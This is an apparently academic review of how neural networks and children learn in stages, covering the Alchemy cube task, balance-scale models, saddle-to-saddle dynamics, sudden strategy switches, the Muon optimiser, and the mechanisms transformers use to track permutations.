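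The addition result is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt changes, because the researchers knew in advance which digits required a carry. The English result is less certain because they chose the labels partly by hand after seeing the groups, and had discarded directions in which the average loss rose. They also regard the best choice of directions as an open question, and other directions could show different breakthroughs. The method requires very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they used it only on small models.

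Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough points to a natural category, which a model has either learned or not. The measurements show only that certain examples improved together. Digits that need a carry could improve together whether the network had learned a general rule for carrying or a separate rule for each column.

### Learning a hidden cube

It is easier to name what a network has learned when the task has a known structure. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) uses Alchemy, an existing benchmark in which potions transform stones. Each stone has a colour, a size and a roundness, each with three possible values, and a numerical reward with four, so there are 108 possible stones.

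Each version of the game, called a chemistry, uses eight of these stones, one at each corner of an imaginary cube. A potion moves a stone along an edge to a neighbouring corner, where it becomes a different stone. The potions come in three opposite pairs, such as red and green, with one pair for each dimension of the cube. In every chemistry, one corner has a reward of +15, its three neighbours have +1, the next three corners have −1, and the corner opposite the first has −3.

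The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and about 2 million parameters. Its input was a list of examples from one chemistry, each giving a stone, a potion and the resulting stone, followed by a new stone and potion. The network had to choose the resulting stone from all 108. In the main experiment, they left out all examples of one pair of potions and then asked about a potion from that pair. Without these examples, the cube splits into two halves of four stones, and the answer is always in the half without the starting stone. The test chemistries were absent from training, so the network could not succeed by remembering them.

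To analyse the predictions, Saha and colleagues defined three events. A means that the predicted stone is one of the eight in the current chemistry, B that it is in the correct half, and C that it is exactly right. A prediction that satisfies C also satisfies B, and one that satisfies B also satisfies A, so the accuracy is a product of three factors:

P[C] = P[A] × P[B | A] × P[C | A and B]

Here P[B | A] is the proportion in the correct half among predictions from the right chemistry, and P[C | A and B] is the proportion exactly right among predictions in the correct half. The factors have definite expected values for a network that guesses evenly within some set of stones:

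| The network guesses among | P[A] | P[B given A] | P[C given A and B] | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 108 stones | 7.4% | 50% | 25% | 0.9% |
| the eight stones in the chemistry | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| the four stones in the correct half | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| the starting stone's three neighbours | 100% | 33.3% | 100% | 33.3% |

The network learned to find the eight stones first, then the exact stone within the correct half, and finally the correct half itself, although one might expect it to learn the half before the exact stone. P[A] rose to nearly 100% between about epochs 20 and 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. P[C | A and B] rose between about epochs 100 and 240, while the network still did no better than chance at choosing the correct half. P[B | A] rose last, between about epochs 220 and 320, and the network solved the task only then.

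### The reward shortcut

Saha and colleagues attribute this order to a shortcut through the reward. A potion applied to the +15 stone always gives a +1 stone, and the only +1 stones are its three neighbours. Two of them are in the same half as the +15 stone, and the third, which is the answer, is in the other half. A network that guesses among the three will choose the correct half only a third of the time, but whenever it does, it also chooses the right stone. P[C | A and B] can therefore reach 100% before the network can identify the answer.

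P[B | A] fell below 50% between about epochs 100 and 200, as expected if the network went from guessing among eight stones to guessing among three neighbours. During this period, the network also chose the two neighbours in the wrong half more and more often, and later stopped choosing them.

The reward alone does not explain all of it. A +1 stone can turn into the +15 stone or a −1 stone, so there are four candidates, and one of them is not a neighbour. A network that guessed evenly among the candidates with an allowed reward would be right 1/3 of the time for two of the eight starting stones and 1/4 of the time for the other six, or about 27% on average. Early in training, Saha and colleagues found proportions of about 1/3 and 1/4 among predictions with an allowed reward. But a network that guessed evenly among all eight stones would produce the same proportions, so the growing preference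 for neighbours is better evidence. The network may also have used the examples in its input, which directly show the two neighbours in the wrong half.

The surprising order depends partly on the choice of events. The answer is always a neighbour of the starting stone, so one could replace B with N, the event that the prediction is a neighbour. The accuracy is then P[A] × P[N | A] × P[C | A and N]. On these measures, a network that takes the shortcut narrows its guesses in the expected order, from eight stones to three and then to one.

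To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers ablated it at every checkpoint by replacing it with a token for unknown words, zeroing its vector, or blocking attention to it. They applied each method to every reward in the input and, separately, to the starting stone's reward alone.

With every reward missing, accuracy stayed below 10%. This shows little about the shortcut, because the reward is part of the answer, and a network that had worked out the other three features would still have to guess the reward. Removing only the starting stone's reward was more informative. Accuracy eventually rose above 40% but never reached 100%, and the order of the later stages reversed. P[B | A] no longer dipped and was now consistently higher than P[C | A and B].

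This supports the explanation, since the dip disappeared along with the information the shortcut needs. The same checkpoints therefore show two different orders of stages, depending on what the input includes. The experiment does not show how a network would learn without the starting stone's reward throughout training, because all these networks had learned with it present.

### Other versions of the task, frozen layers and failed runs

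In another version of the task, the network was given the effect of each individual potion and had to predict the result of two to five potions in a row. It first learned to limit its answer to the eight stones, then to the stones reachable with the given number of potions, and finally to the exact stone. On a cube, the reachable stones depend only on whether the number of potions is odd or even, so the middle stage resembles the odd-or-even shortcut for the cups. Longer sequences did not take noticeably longer to learn.

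In the reverse task, which was harder, the network was given only the results of several potions in a row and had to infer the effect of one. Accuracy stayed at 12.5%, the level expected from guessing among eight stones, for many epochs. This plateau lasted longer when the examples contained more potions. To look for smaller steps of progress during the plateau, the researchers tested whether the network had narrowed its guesses to a set of six stones. It had not, but the test cannot rule out progress that leaves the guesses unchanged.

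Saha and colleagues also examined which parts of the network had to keep changing. They froze one layer at a chosen epoch, continued to train the rest, and measured how much later each factor reached 95%. In the main task, freezing any of the four transformer layers soon after the first stage caused long delays, and in some runs the network did not find the correct half within the 1,000 epochs allowed. Freezing a layer later caused shorter delays, and freezing the embedding had little effect. The later stages therefore required further changes in the transformer layers, but the experiment does not show what those changes did. It also does not prove that a network must complete the first stage before it can begin the others, because the researchers never blocked the first stage on its own.

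The researchers trained 54 networks on the main task with different seeds and training settings. All of them completed the first two stages, but only about 7% (roughly four) completed the third within 1,000 epochs. A record of the first two stages would therefore not have helped predict which networks would complete the third. The epochs given above come from the fastest successful run for each seed.

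The order of stages also varied among failed runs. In the reverse task with five potions per example, some failed networks improved at picking the exact stone from the correct set before they could find that set. Their wrong answers always had a reward that one potion could produce, so these networks too seem to have relied on the reward.

### What the sub-skills leave open

A researcher can learn from the factorisation which sets of stones a network can narrow its answers to, but not how the network does so. At least two procedures solve the main task completely. Suppose the examples leave out pink and turquoise. Each stone then appears with one potion from each remaining pair, such as red and yellow, and exactly one stone in the other half appears with the same two. A network can find the answer by looking for the other stone with those two potions, without working out the halves.

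A network could also follow the examples from stone to stone to find the two halves, and then match the highest-reward stone in one half to the highest-reward stone in the other. These two stones are always neighbours. If the yellow potion leads from the first stone to the starting stone, it also leads from the second to the answer.

Both procedures give 100% on all three factors, so a perfect score for P[B | A] does not mean that the network represents the two halves internally. The final rise could look the same under either procedure, and Saha and colleagues did not try to locate the circuits responsible. Accuracy drops without the starting stone's reward, which is evidence against the procedure that matches potions, because that procedure does not need the reward if the other features identify the stone. But this evidence is weak, because an input with a missing reward was unlike anything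 in training and could have disrupted either procedure.

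## Why stages alone do not show that a network follows rules

On the cube task, the final rise in accuracy fitted at least two procedures. In research on child development, some psychologists have drawn a stronger conclusion from stages, namely that the child switches between separate rules. In outline, the argument is:

1. The learner moves between distinct levels of performance and spends little time between them.
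2. Small adjustments to the strengths of connections would produce gradual improvement.
3. The learner therefore switches from one discrete rule to another.

A discrete rule is one that a learner either uses or doesn't use. This is narrower than the sense of "rule" in the previous sections, where every network follows a rule, even if it is only "multiply the inputs by these numbers and add the results".

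### The balance scale

In the balance scale task, which Inhelder and Piaget introduced in the 1950s, a child sees a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the pivot. A pin holds the beam still, and the child predicts which side would fall without the pin, or whether the beam would balance. The right answer depends on the torque on each side, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot.

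In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children answer by one of four rules. With Rule I, a child compares only the numbers of weights. With Rule II, the child also compares the distances, but only if the numbers are equal. Two problems show how these rules work:

| Left side | Right side | Torques | Rule I | Rule II | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights at distance 2 | 3 weights at distance 4 | 6 and 12 | balance | right falls | right falls |
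| 3 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 4 | 6 and 8 | left falls | left falls | right falls |

On this account, a child who starts to get the first problem right but still gets the second wrong has moved from Rule I to Rule II. A child using Rule III always considers both weight and distance but guesses or muddles through when the two point to different sides. Only Rule IV, which compares the torques, gives the right answer to every problem.

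Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, contrast this view with one in which a child's sensitivity to distance grows gradually. On the gradual view, "Rule I" and "Rule II" are approximate descriptions of how children behave at different times. Both views allow for long periods of stable performance, so they differ mainly in how they describe the transition. Much of the evidence for a discrete switch comes from Jansen and van der Maas (2001), who published the answers that 314 children aged 6 to 10 gave to 40 problems.

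They analysed these answers with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into a few groups and estimates how likely each group is to get each problem right. In the first test, 52% of the children belonged to a group that was right 98% of the time when only the weights differed, but 2% of the time when only the distances differed. Another 39% belonged to a group that got 90% of the distance problems right. The two groups' answers look very much like those that Rule I and Rule II would produce.

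But the method assumes that separate groups exist, so finding them is not independent evidence for discrete rules. Its results also depend on the researcher's choices. In the published analysis, the Rule II group shrank from 39% to 32% of the children between the first test and a later one, although the children's scores improved. When Schapiro and McClelland used the same group definitions for both tests, the Rule II group grew, from 39% to 50% under the first test's definitions and from 24% to 32% under the later test's.

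Jansen and van der Maas also used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems in which a smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden change in behaviour. The theory predicts signs of such a change, called catastrophe flags. The researchers found four of the five flags they looked for. The children's scores clustered around the values expected from Rule I and Rule II (bimodality), and relatively few scores fell in between (inaccessibility).

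The other two flags came from a series of problems with equal numbers of weights, in which the difference in distance grew from 1 to 5 and then shrank back to 1. Suppose a child answers "balance" until the difference reaches 4, then gives the right answer until the difference falls below 2. At a difference of 3, the child's answer depends on whether the difference is growing or shrinking, a pattern called hysteresis. If the child never goes back to "balance", the pattern is a sudden jump. A child who was only better at noticing large differences would change answers at the same point in both directions.

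Jansen and van der Maas treated hysteresis as sufficient evidence of a discontinuous change, but only 7 of 314 children showed it. Another 26 showed a sudden jump, and 11 changed at the same point in both directions. In a control series, where only the shade of the weights changed, no child showed hysteresis and 9 showed a sudden jump. They did not find the fifth flag, a sharper split between the two clusters when the scale held more weights.

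### Networks on the balance scale

Other researchers had already trained neural networks on this task to test whether gradual learning could produce the same stages. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas, Jansen and colleagues (2007) re-examined these models and trained new ones with cascade-correlation, a method that adds units to a network during training. They applied latent class analysis to the networks' answers and found some of the rules that children use, but also rules that nobody had seen before. Their results strongly suggested that the networks could not master torque.

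This is a serious objection to using the networks as models of children, because a good model should make the mistakes that children make and few others. It is a weaker objection to the possibility that gradual learning produces stages, because the networks still go through stages, even if those stages differ from a child's.

Schapiro and McClelland used McClelland's 1989 network, which had 20 inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, L and R. They counted an answer as "left falls" if L was above 2/3, "right falls" if L was below 1/3, and "balance" otherwise. Gradient descent changed the connections slightly after every training problem. The network contained no list of rules, but its answers could still change abruptly, as multiple-choice scores can. On the first problem in the table above, the answer changes from "balance" to "right falls" as soon as L drifts below 1/3.

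The researchers trained ten networks and tested them after each pass through the training problems, treating each session's scores as one child's. The scores formed the same two clusters as the children's. But the networks showed no hysteresis or sudden jumps, because nothing in them changed during a test, so the same problem always got the same answer.

Schapiro and McClelland therefore made two additions. They added random noise to the hidden units during tests, and they let the network adjust how strongly these units responded to weight and to distance. After each answer, the adjustment made the network's response more definite. Outputs of 0.83 and 0.21, for example, count as "left falls", so the adjustment would push them towards 1 and 0. The network's sensitivity to distance still varied by degrees, but the missing patterns now appeared:

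| Pattern as the difference in distance grows and shrinks | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Change at the same point in both directions | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

This is good evidence that the flags do not require discrete rules. Many of the children's jumps were also small. In 13 of the 26 cases, the child changed answers when the difference went from 1 to 2, as one would expect from a child who was already fairly sensitive to distance.

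The results are weaker evidence that children learn as this network does. Schapiro and McClelland designed the additions to account for data they already had, and chose this version over others that fitted less well. In one rejected version, the network adjusted its connections during the test. It also showed hysteresis and sudden jumps, but its scores fell between the first and later tests because it had become biased towards one side of the scale, so these flags can appear while a learner is getting worse. The training set also contained nine extra copies of every problem with equal distances, which made weight more important than distance, so the researchers had partly fixed the order of the stages in advance.

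Some children changed more abruptly than the network did. Of the 54 children who had the typical Rule I score on the first test and scored higher on the later one, 23 went straight to the Rule II score or above. The network did so in 7 of 65 comparable test sessions. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules, and that people who solve the hardest problems may well multiply weight by distance. Their network therefore does not resolve the objection about torque.

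A model with an all-or-nothing step can produce the same patterns. Van Rijn and colleagues built one that uses distance only if the difference in distance is noticeable enough. With different settings, it shows hysteresis, sudden jumps and changes at the same point in both directions. The patterns alone don't favour either model, although Schapiro and McClelland object that nobody had checked whether Van Rijn and colleagues' model produces them as often as children do.

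### Stages from multiplying matrices

The balance-scale network has nonlinear units, and the researchers converted its outputs into three possible answers, so these features might cause its stages. But a two-layer linear network can also learn in stages, even though it has neither feature. Each of its layers multiplies its input by a matrix, so the two layers together can compute only what a single matrix could.

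Take a network with two independent inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One output should be four times the first input, and the other should equal the second input. The route from an input to its output passes through two weights, u in the first layer and v in the second, so the output is uv times the input. Let a = uv be the present strength of a route and s the strength it should have, which is 4 or 1. The average loss for this route is ½(s − a)². Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

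τ du/dt = v(s − a)

τ dv/dt = u(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. If u and v start equal, they stay equal, so u² = v² = a. By the product rule,

τ da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a slows learning down as the route approaches its final strength. The factor a slows it down at the start, because the change in each weight is proportional to the other weight. When both weights are tiny, both change very slowly, and as they grow they speed each other up. The result is an S-shaped curve:

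a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) × e^(−2st/τ))

Here a₀ is the strength at the start. The curve reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

If both routes start at 0.001, the route of strength 4 reaches half strength at about 1.04τ and the route of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. The total loss starts at about 8.5 and falls to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong route. It then hardly changes, going from 0.48 at 1.6τ to 0.45 at 2τ, before the weak route grows and the loss falls to zero.

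The same approach works when the inputs and outputs are not neatly paired. One can separate the correlations between them into independent patterns, or modes, each with its own strength. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) shows that the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from the slowly varying logarithm in the formula above.

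*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) compares this with learning in a network with only one layer of weights. There, the strength b of a route follows τ db/dt = s − b, so improvement is fastest at the start and slows steadily. Both routes in the example would reach half strength at 0.69τ, with no plateau. The two-layer network learns in stages because it multiplies one adjustable weight by another.

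The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights that already line up with the modes. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning in deep linear networks* (2018) reports that networks with random starting weights behave similarly but with a delay, because their weights first have to line up, which takes longer in deeper networks.

The size of the starting weights makes a larger difference. If both routes start at 0.5 instead of 0.001, the weak route is at half strength from the beginning and the strong route reaches half strength at 0.24τ, so the plateau disappears. Training moves towards the same parameters in both cases, so in this example the presence or absence of stages is not evidence of which mechanism the finished network uses.

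On the plateau, one could say the network follows the rule "use the first input and ignore the second", much as a psychologist might say a child follows Rule I. This description is fairly accurate, but nothing in the network switches the rule on or off. The route from the second input exists throughout training and grows continuously.

### From one saddle to the next

The plateau in this example lies near a saddle, a point where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The network starts near one saddle, where both routes have zero strength, and later passes near another, where only the strong route has grown. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) argue in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that similar movements between saddles explain stages in many kinds of network.

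They prove part of this for a very broad class of networks, including deep networks and networks with attention. If training would come to rest at some point in a narrow network, a wider network of the same design has resting points that compute the same function. One way to construct such a point is to copy a unit and divide its output between the two copies. They also prove that training changes two units with identical weights in the same way, so the units stay identical and the network continues to act like a narrower one. These theorems show that wide networks contain such resting points and paths between them, but not that training follows those paths.

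To study that question, Zhang and colleagues analysed two kinds of two-layer network. In linear networks, the strongest mode grows first, as in the example above. In networks where a unit's output depends on products of its own weights, such as linear attention (a simplified form of attention), a single unit grows first. A simple equation for this kind of growth is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at v = 0.001 and another at v = 0.0009, the second has reached only about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. Small random differences at the start can therefore cause attention heads to develop one at a time.

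The formal results describe early growth from small random weights under simplified equations. Zhang and colleagues support the full sequence of stages with heuristic arguments and simulations, and for deep networks they offer a conjecture that agrees with their simulations. Other proofs have similar limits. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that a common type of deep network leaves its first saddle with a bias towards simple weight matrices, but only suggests that it then visits other saddles. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves saddle-to-saddle learning for a class of functions in two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about training.

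Linear networks and linear attention can have similar loss curves for different reasons. In linear networks, the plateaus depend on the data. When Zhang and colleagues made all modes equally strong, only the initial plateau remained. In linear attention, equal modes shortened the plateaus but did not remove them. Adding heads also shortened them, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. Adding units to a linear network had little effect. A plateau may therefore come from the structure of the task or from the random starting weights.

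Other networks have no such stages. Large random starting weights generally prevent them, as in the example that started at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues think that two-layer networks with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, probably do not generally move from saddle to saddle.

### Sudden insight in people and small networks

People can work on a task for a long time without progress and then improve within a few attempts. Such sudden insight might seem to require something more than gradual learning. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared 99 people with 99 very small networks on a task with a hidden shortcut.

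Participants saw clouds of moving dots, either orange or purple, and had to press one of two keys. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct. At first, only the direction of motion predicted the right key. In the hardest clouds, few dots moved together, and accuracy was about 60%. Later, without any announcement, the colour also began to predict the right key. Anyone who discovered this could answer even the hardest trials easily.

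Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted an improvement as sudden if it was steeper than any in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this measure, 49 of the 99 people improved suddenly, on average 130 trials after colour became useful. In a questionnaire afterwards, 39 of these 49 said they had used colour.

Each network received one number for motion and one for colour, and answered according to the sign of

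g(m) × w(m) × motion + g(c) × w(c) × colour + noise

The letters m and c stand for motion and colour. Each input had a weight w and a gate g, and gradient descent with added noise adjusted both. Training also penalised large gates, which pushed the gate for a useless input towards zero. Of the 99 networks, 46 switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials.

The explanation is similar to that for the stages in the linear network, because colour's influence depends on the product of two adjustable numbers. While colour was useless, the penalty kept its gate near zero in all the networks, but noise gave some of them larger colour weights than others. When colour became useful, the average colour weight was 1.2 in the networks that would later switch and 0.4 in the rest, although their gates did not differ. Löwe and colleagues call these weights "silent knowledge", because they have almost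 no effect while the gate is closed. The term overstates what the weights contain, since they came from noise at a time when colour predicted nothing. They still affected switching, because when the researchers gave 99 new networks the average weights of the switching group, the proportion that switched rose to 71%.

The similarity between the number of people who switched (49) and the number of networks that did (46) means less than it seems to, because the number of networks that switch depends on how they are trained. Without noise in training, no network switched, and with enough noise all of them did. A stronger penalty on the gates also reduced the number of switches. Löwe and colleagues matched each network's accuracy on motion to that of one person, but the networks that switched were no more likely than chance to be matched with people who switched. In a version with a hidden layer,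 only 18% of the networks switched suddenly.

Networks with a penalty on the squares of the gates, or with no penalty, did not show the same variation in whether and when they switched. The experiment is strong evidence that a sudden change of strategy can arise without a separate mechanism for insight, but it cannot show that people have no such mechanism.

### Stages under a different optimiser

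The results so far concern gradient descent, but developers also use other optimisers, which are procedures that turn gradients into changes in the parameters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that developers have recently started using to train language models, including DeepSeek-V4. For each layer, Muon takes the matrix of changes that gradient descent would make and rescales all its modes to about the same size.

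In the linear example, this would make u and v grow at the same constant speed on both routes. If the speed is 1 and the weights start near zero, then a = t². The weak route reaches its full strength of 1 at t = 1, and the strong route reaches its full strength of 4 at t = 2. Both routes grow together and the weak one finishes first, whereas gradient descent learned the strong route first and the weak one after a plateau. Dragutinović and colleagues give the general result for a simplified version of Muon, and credit it to earlier work by Vasudeva and others. They also find that gradient descent develops the heads of linear attention one by one, while simplified Muon develops them all at once.

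The choice of optimiser also affected the finished networks. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in images where the position of an extra pixel also identified the digit. They then tested the networks on images where the handwriting and the pixel indicated different digits. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches of examples, relied mainly on the handwriting, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. On digits without the extra pixel, gradient descent gave better results if the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon gave better results if it had been bright.

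In another experiment, a linear network had to match four items with four answers across seven input formats and seven output formats. Training covered only 14 of the 49 format combinations. With stochastic gradient descent, the network also handled the combinations left out of training, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, the dimension of the underlying task. With simplified Muon, it learned the training combinations equally well but did poorly on the others.

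Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gradual progression from simple to complex solutions. That is plausible, but changing the optimiser changes more than the stages. Both networks had reached near-perfect performance on the training combinations, but the tests on new combinations and the rank of the shared layer revealed the difference between their solutions.

### What a stage can still indicate

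The argument for discrete rules fails because it assumes that small adjustments to connections always produce gradual improvement, and the two-layer linear network is a counterexample. Its other premise, that learners move between distinct levels, is sometimes true, but this depends on the measure and on how many intermediate cases one ignores. On the balance scale, 31 of the 54 children who improved from the Rule I score landed between the two supposed levels.

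Stages may still slightly favour discrete rules. The strength of this evidence depends on how often each kind of learning would produce stages. If learning discrete rules produced stages 90% of the time, and gradual learning without such rules produced them 60% of the time, seeing stages would multiply the odds in favour of discrete rules by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Even odds would become three to two, which would still leave considerable doubt.

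A plateau is more informative about what a network has learned so far. As with the cups, a researcher who knows the task can use the loss on the plateau to guess what the network still lacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest more generally that a network on any plateau would be computing something a narrower network could compute, provided they have found all the resting points that occur under reasonable conditions. They leave open whether they have.

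Researchers can test explanations for a plateau by changing the starting weights, the number of units, the strength of patterns in the data or the optimiser, and comparing the new curves with what each explanation predicts. Identifying the network's rule requires candidate rules that predict different abilities during the plateau. In the permutation task, for example, only one of the two procedures involves working out the odd-or-even part first.

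## When stages separate two mechanisms: tracking permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a row of objects. Composing two permutations means finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Three objects have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations, which form the set S3, and five objects have 120, which form S5. A permutation's parity is the odd-or-even property from the cup example. A list of permutations is odd exactly when it contains an odd number of odd permutations, so counting those is enough to find the list's parity.

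Li and colleagues chose this task partly because David Barrington proved in the 1980s that many other problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be translated into composing permutations of five objects. His theorem doesn't imply that a language model does this translation. The task is useful for studying stages because researchers can write down several complete procedures in advance and work out what each would look like inside a transformer.

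### Four ways to follow the cups

Suppose the cups start in the order ABC and the list has four instructions:

1. Swap the first two cups.
2. Move the last cup to the front.
3. Swap the last two cups.
4. Swap the first two cups.

The sequential procedure updates the row one instruction at a time: ABC, BAC, CBA, CAB, ACB. If each layer of a transformer carries out one step, a list of 100 instructions needs about 100 layers. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so it could not solve the longer lists this way.

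The associative procedure combines neighbouring instructions before applying them to any particular row. Instructions 1 and 2 together reverse the row, and instructions 3 and 4 together move the last cup to the front. Reversing ABC gives CBA, and then moving the last cup to the front gives ACB. Each round doubles the number of instructions in a combination, so seven rounds are enough for 100 instructions (2^7 = 128).

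The parity-associative procedure first counts the odd instructions. Each of the three swaps is odd, while moving the last cup to the front is even because it takes two swaps. Three odd instructions make the whole list odd, which leaves BAC, CBA and ACB as the possible orders.

A network could choose among these by computing which cup ends up last. The first two instructions together are odd and leave A last. The only odd order with A last is CBA, so B is in the middle. The other two instructions together move the middle cup to the end, so B finishes last, and the only odd order with B last is ACB. This is just one way to do the second part of the procedure, which Li and colleagues leave vague because the networks seemed to do it differently in different runs.

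The parallel procedure works for three cups but probably not for five. Every permutation of three cups is a rotation of the row, with or without a swap, and moving a rotation past a swap reverses the rotation's direction. A network can therefore find the answer from the parity of the swaps and the total rotation modulo 3, counting each rotation forwards or backwards according to whether it moves past an even or odd number of swaps. A fixed number of layers can do this for a list of any length.

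### What each procedure would look like inside

To distinguish the four, Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They took two lists that differed only in the first instruction. They ran the network on the second list, but at one layer they replaced the internal states from the start of the list up to a chosen position with those from the first list. If the answer changed to that of the first list, the replaced states contained all the information about the first instruction that the later layers still needed.

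In an associative network, the state at each position covers two instructions after one round, four after two rounds, and so on. The effect of the first instruction spreads along the list, and the researcher has to replace about twice as many positions with every round. A parity-associative network shows the same doubling pattern when both lists have the same parity. If their parities differ, the final position holds the parity of the second list after the early layers, and replacing earlier positions produces an answer with the wrong parity.

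A second set of predictions concerns probes. One probe tests for the current order of the objects at each position, and another tests only for the parity of that order.

| Procedure | Positions to replace, layer by layer | Positions where a probe can read the order | Positions where a probe can read the parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more per layer | one more per layer | one more per layer, or no improvement |
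| Parallel | few at first; after a fixed layer, replacement has no effect | all, after a fixed layer | all, after a fixed layer |
| Associative | doubles | doubles | doubles, or no improvement |
| Parity-associative | doubles if parities match; if they differ, earlier positions cannot restore the answer after the early layers | doubles | all, after a few layers |

"No improvement" is possible because a network can represent all six orders so that a simple probe can tell them apart but can't separate the odd ones from the even ones.

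### Two kinds of finished network

For each of S3 and S5, the researchers generated a million different lists of 100 permutations and used 90% of them for training. The network had to predict the current order after every permutation, so each list required 100 predictions. Most runs started from a Pythia-160M model pretrained on ordinary text. Others used different model sizes, GPT-2 models, or random initial weights.

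The finished networks that Li and colleagues examined fell into two groups, one with the associative signatures and one with the parity-associative signatures. The two methods always agreed on each network's group. Li and colleagues also repeated the patching on 200 pairs of lists and trained ten probes of each kind on different samples, and the results hardly varied. These repetitions show that the signatures are stable within a network, but they don't measure how much networks of the same type differ.

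Other measurements fitted the same division. In parity-associative networks, some attention heads in the early layers attended mainly to odd instructions, which a network needs to do to count them. One such head in an S3 network gave significantly more attention to odd instructions than to even ones at 90.1% of the list lengths tested, while no head in an associative S3 network did so at more than 3.3% of them. In parity-associative S3 networks, the internal states for the six orders also formed a triangular prism, with the three even orders at one end and the three odd orders at the other. The edges between the ends paired each even order with an odd one, and the pairings differed between networks.

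Li and colleagues also recorded the list length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative networks, this length was the same for the order and its parity, but in parity-associative networks it was longer for parity.

Patching, probing, attention and errors could each have divided the networks differently, so their agreement is strong evidence that there are two kinds of network. It is weaker evidence that the networks follow the two written procedures exactly. Li and colleagues call the signatures "necessary, but not sufficient". The doubling pattern, for instance, would fit any network that merges neighbouring stretches of the list, whether it computes the combinations by a general rule or has memorised many of them.

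### Two training histories

The researchers then followed two Pythia models through training on S5, one from each group. Both gradually extended their correct answers to longer lists. In the associative model, accuracy on the order and on its parity improved together. The parity-associative model first learned the parity over all 100 positions, and only then extended its correct predictions of the order.

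A network that has learned only parity would have these ideal values:

| | Orders still possible | Accuracy on the order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, nothing learned | 6 | 16.7% | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| S3, parity learned | 3 | 33.3% | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| S5, nothing learned | 120 | 0.8% | ln 120 ≈ 4.79 |
| S5, parity learned | 60 | 1.7% | ln 60 ≈ 4.09 |

The parity stage lowers the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, in both tasks. For five objects, it raises accuracy on the order by less than one percentage point, so it would be barely noticeable on a plot of that accuracy alone. Parity accuracy rises from 50% to 100% during the same stage.

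The average loss can also be misleading, because networks learn short lists first. An S3 network that gets the first 20 positions right and has learned only parity for the other 80 would have an average loss of 0.80 × ln 3, or about 0.88. A network that gets the first 51 positions right and guesses blindly at the remaining 49 would have nearly the same average loss, 0.49 × ln 6. Telling them apart requires scoring parity and order separately at each position, as Li and colleagues did.

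### From the curve to the mechanism

Suppose a researcher sees that a network learned parity first and has not looked inside it. How confident should the researcher be that the finished network is parity-associative? As with stages and discrete rules, the answer depends on how often each candidate would produce such a curve:

odds after seeing the curve = odds before × P(parity first | parity-associative) / P(parity first | associative)

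Nobody has measured these probabilities on a large sample of networks, so the numbers here are invented. If 90% of parity-associative networks and 10% of associative networks learn parity first, and the two kinds are equally common, then the odds that a network that learns parity first is parity-associative are nine to one, a probability of 90%.

The calculation assumes that the list of candidates is complete. A third kind of network might learn to count odd instructions early in training, later learn to combine the instructions in full, and then stop using the count. Its finished mechanism would be associative, but its learning curve would show parity first. Something like this happened in the modular-addition experiments, where a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in one run and then faded. With the third candidate included, and again with invented numbers, the result is:

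| Finished network | Probability before | Chance of learning parity first | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity-associative | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 62% |
| Associative, never relied on parity | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 7% |
| Associative, discarded parity | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 31% |

A clearer curve would hardly help. Even if networks of the second kind never learned parity first, the probability that the network is parity-associative would rise only to 67%. The curve cannot distinguish a parity-associative network from one that discarded parity, so the odds between those two would stay at their initial two to one.

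Examining the finished network can separate the two mechanisms. Suppose a probe finds parity in the early layers of 95% of parity-associative networks but 5% of the others, and that within each kind the probe's result doesn't depend on the curve. A positive result would then raise the probability that the network is parity-associative from 62% to about 97%. Most of that confidence would come from the probe, and the researcher would be almost as confident without having seen the curve.

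### Sorting networks early

Li and colleagues report that one can identify a network's eventual mechanism very early in training. In their later experiments, they therefore sorted networks after 10,000 training steps by their accuracy on lists of different lengths, without waiting for the full patching and probing signatures. A full run takes about 140,000 steps (900,000 training lists, batches of 128 and 20 passes through the data), so they sorted the networks about 7% of the way through training.

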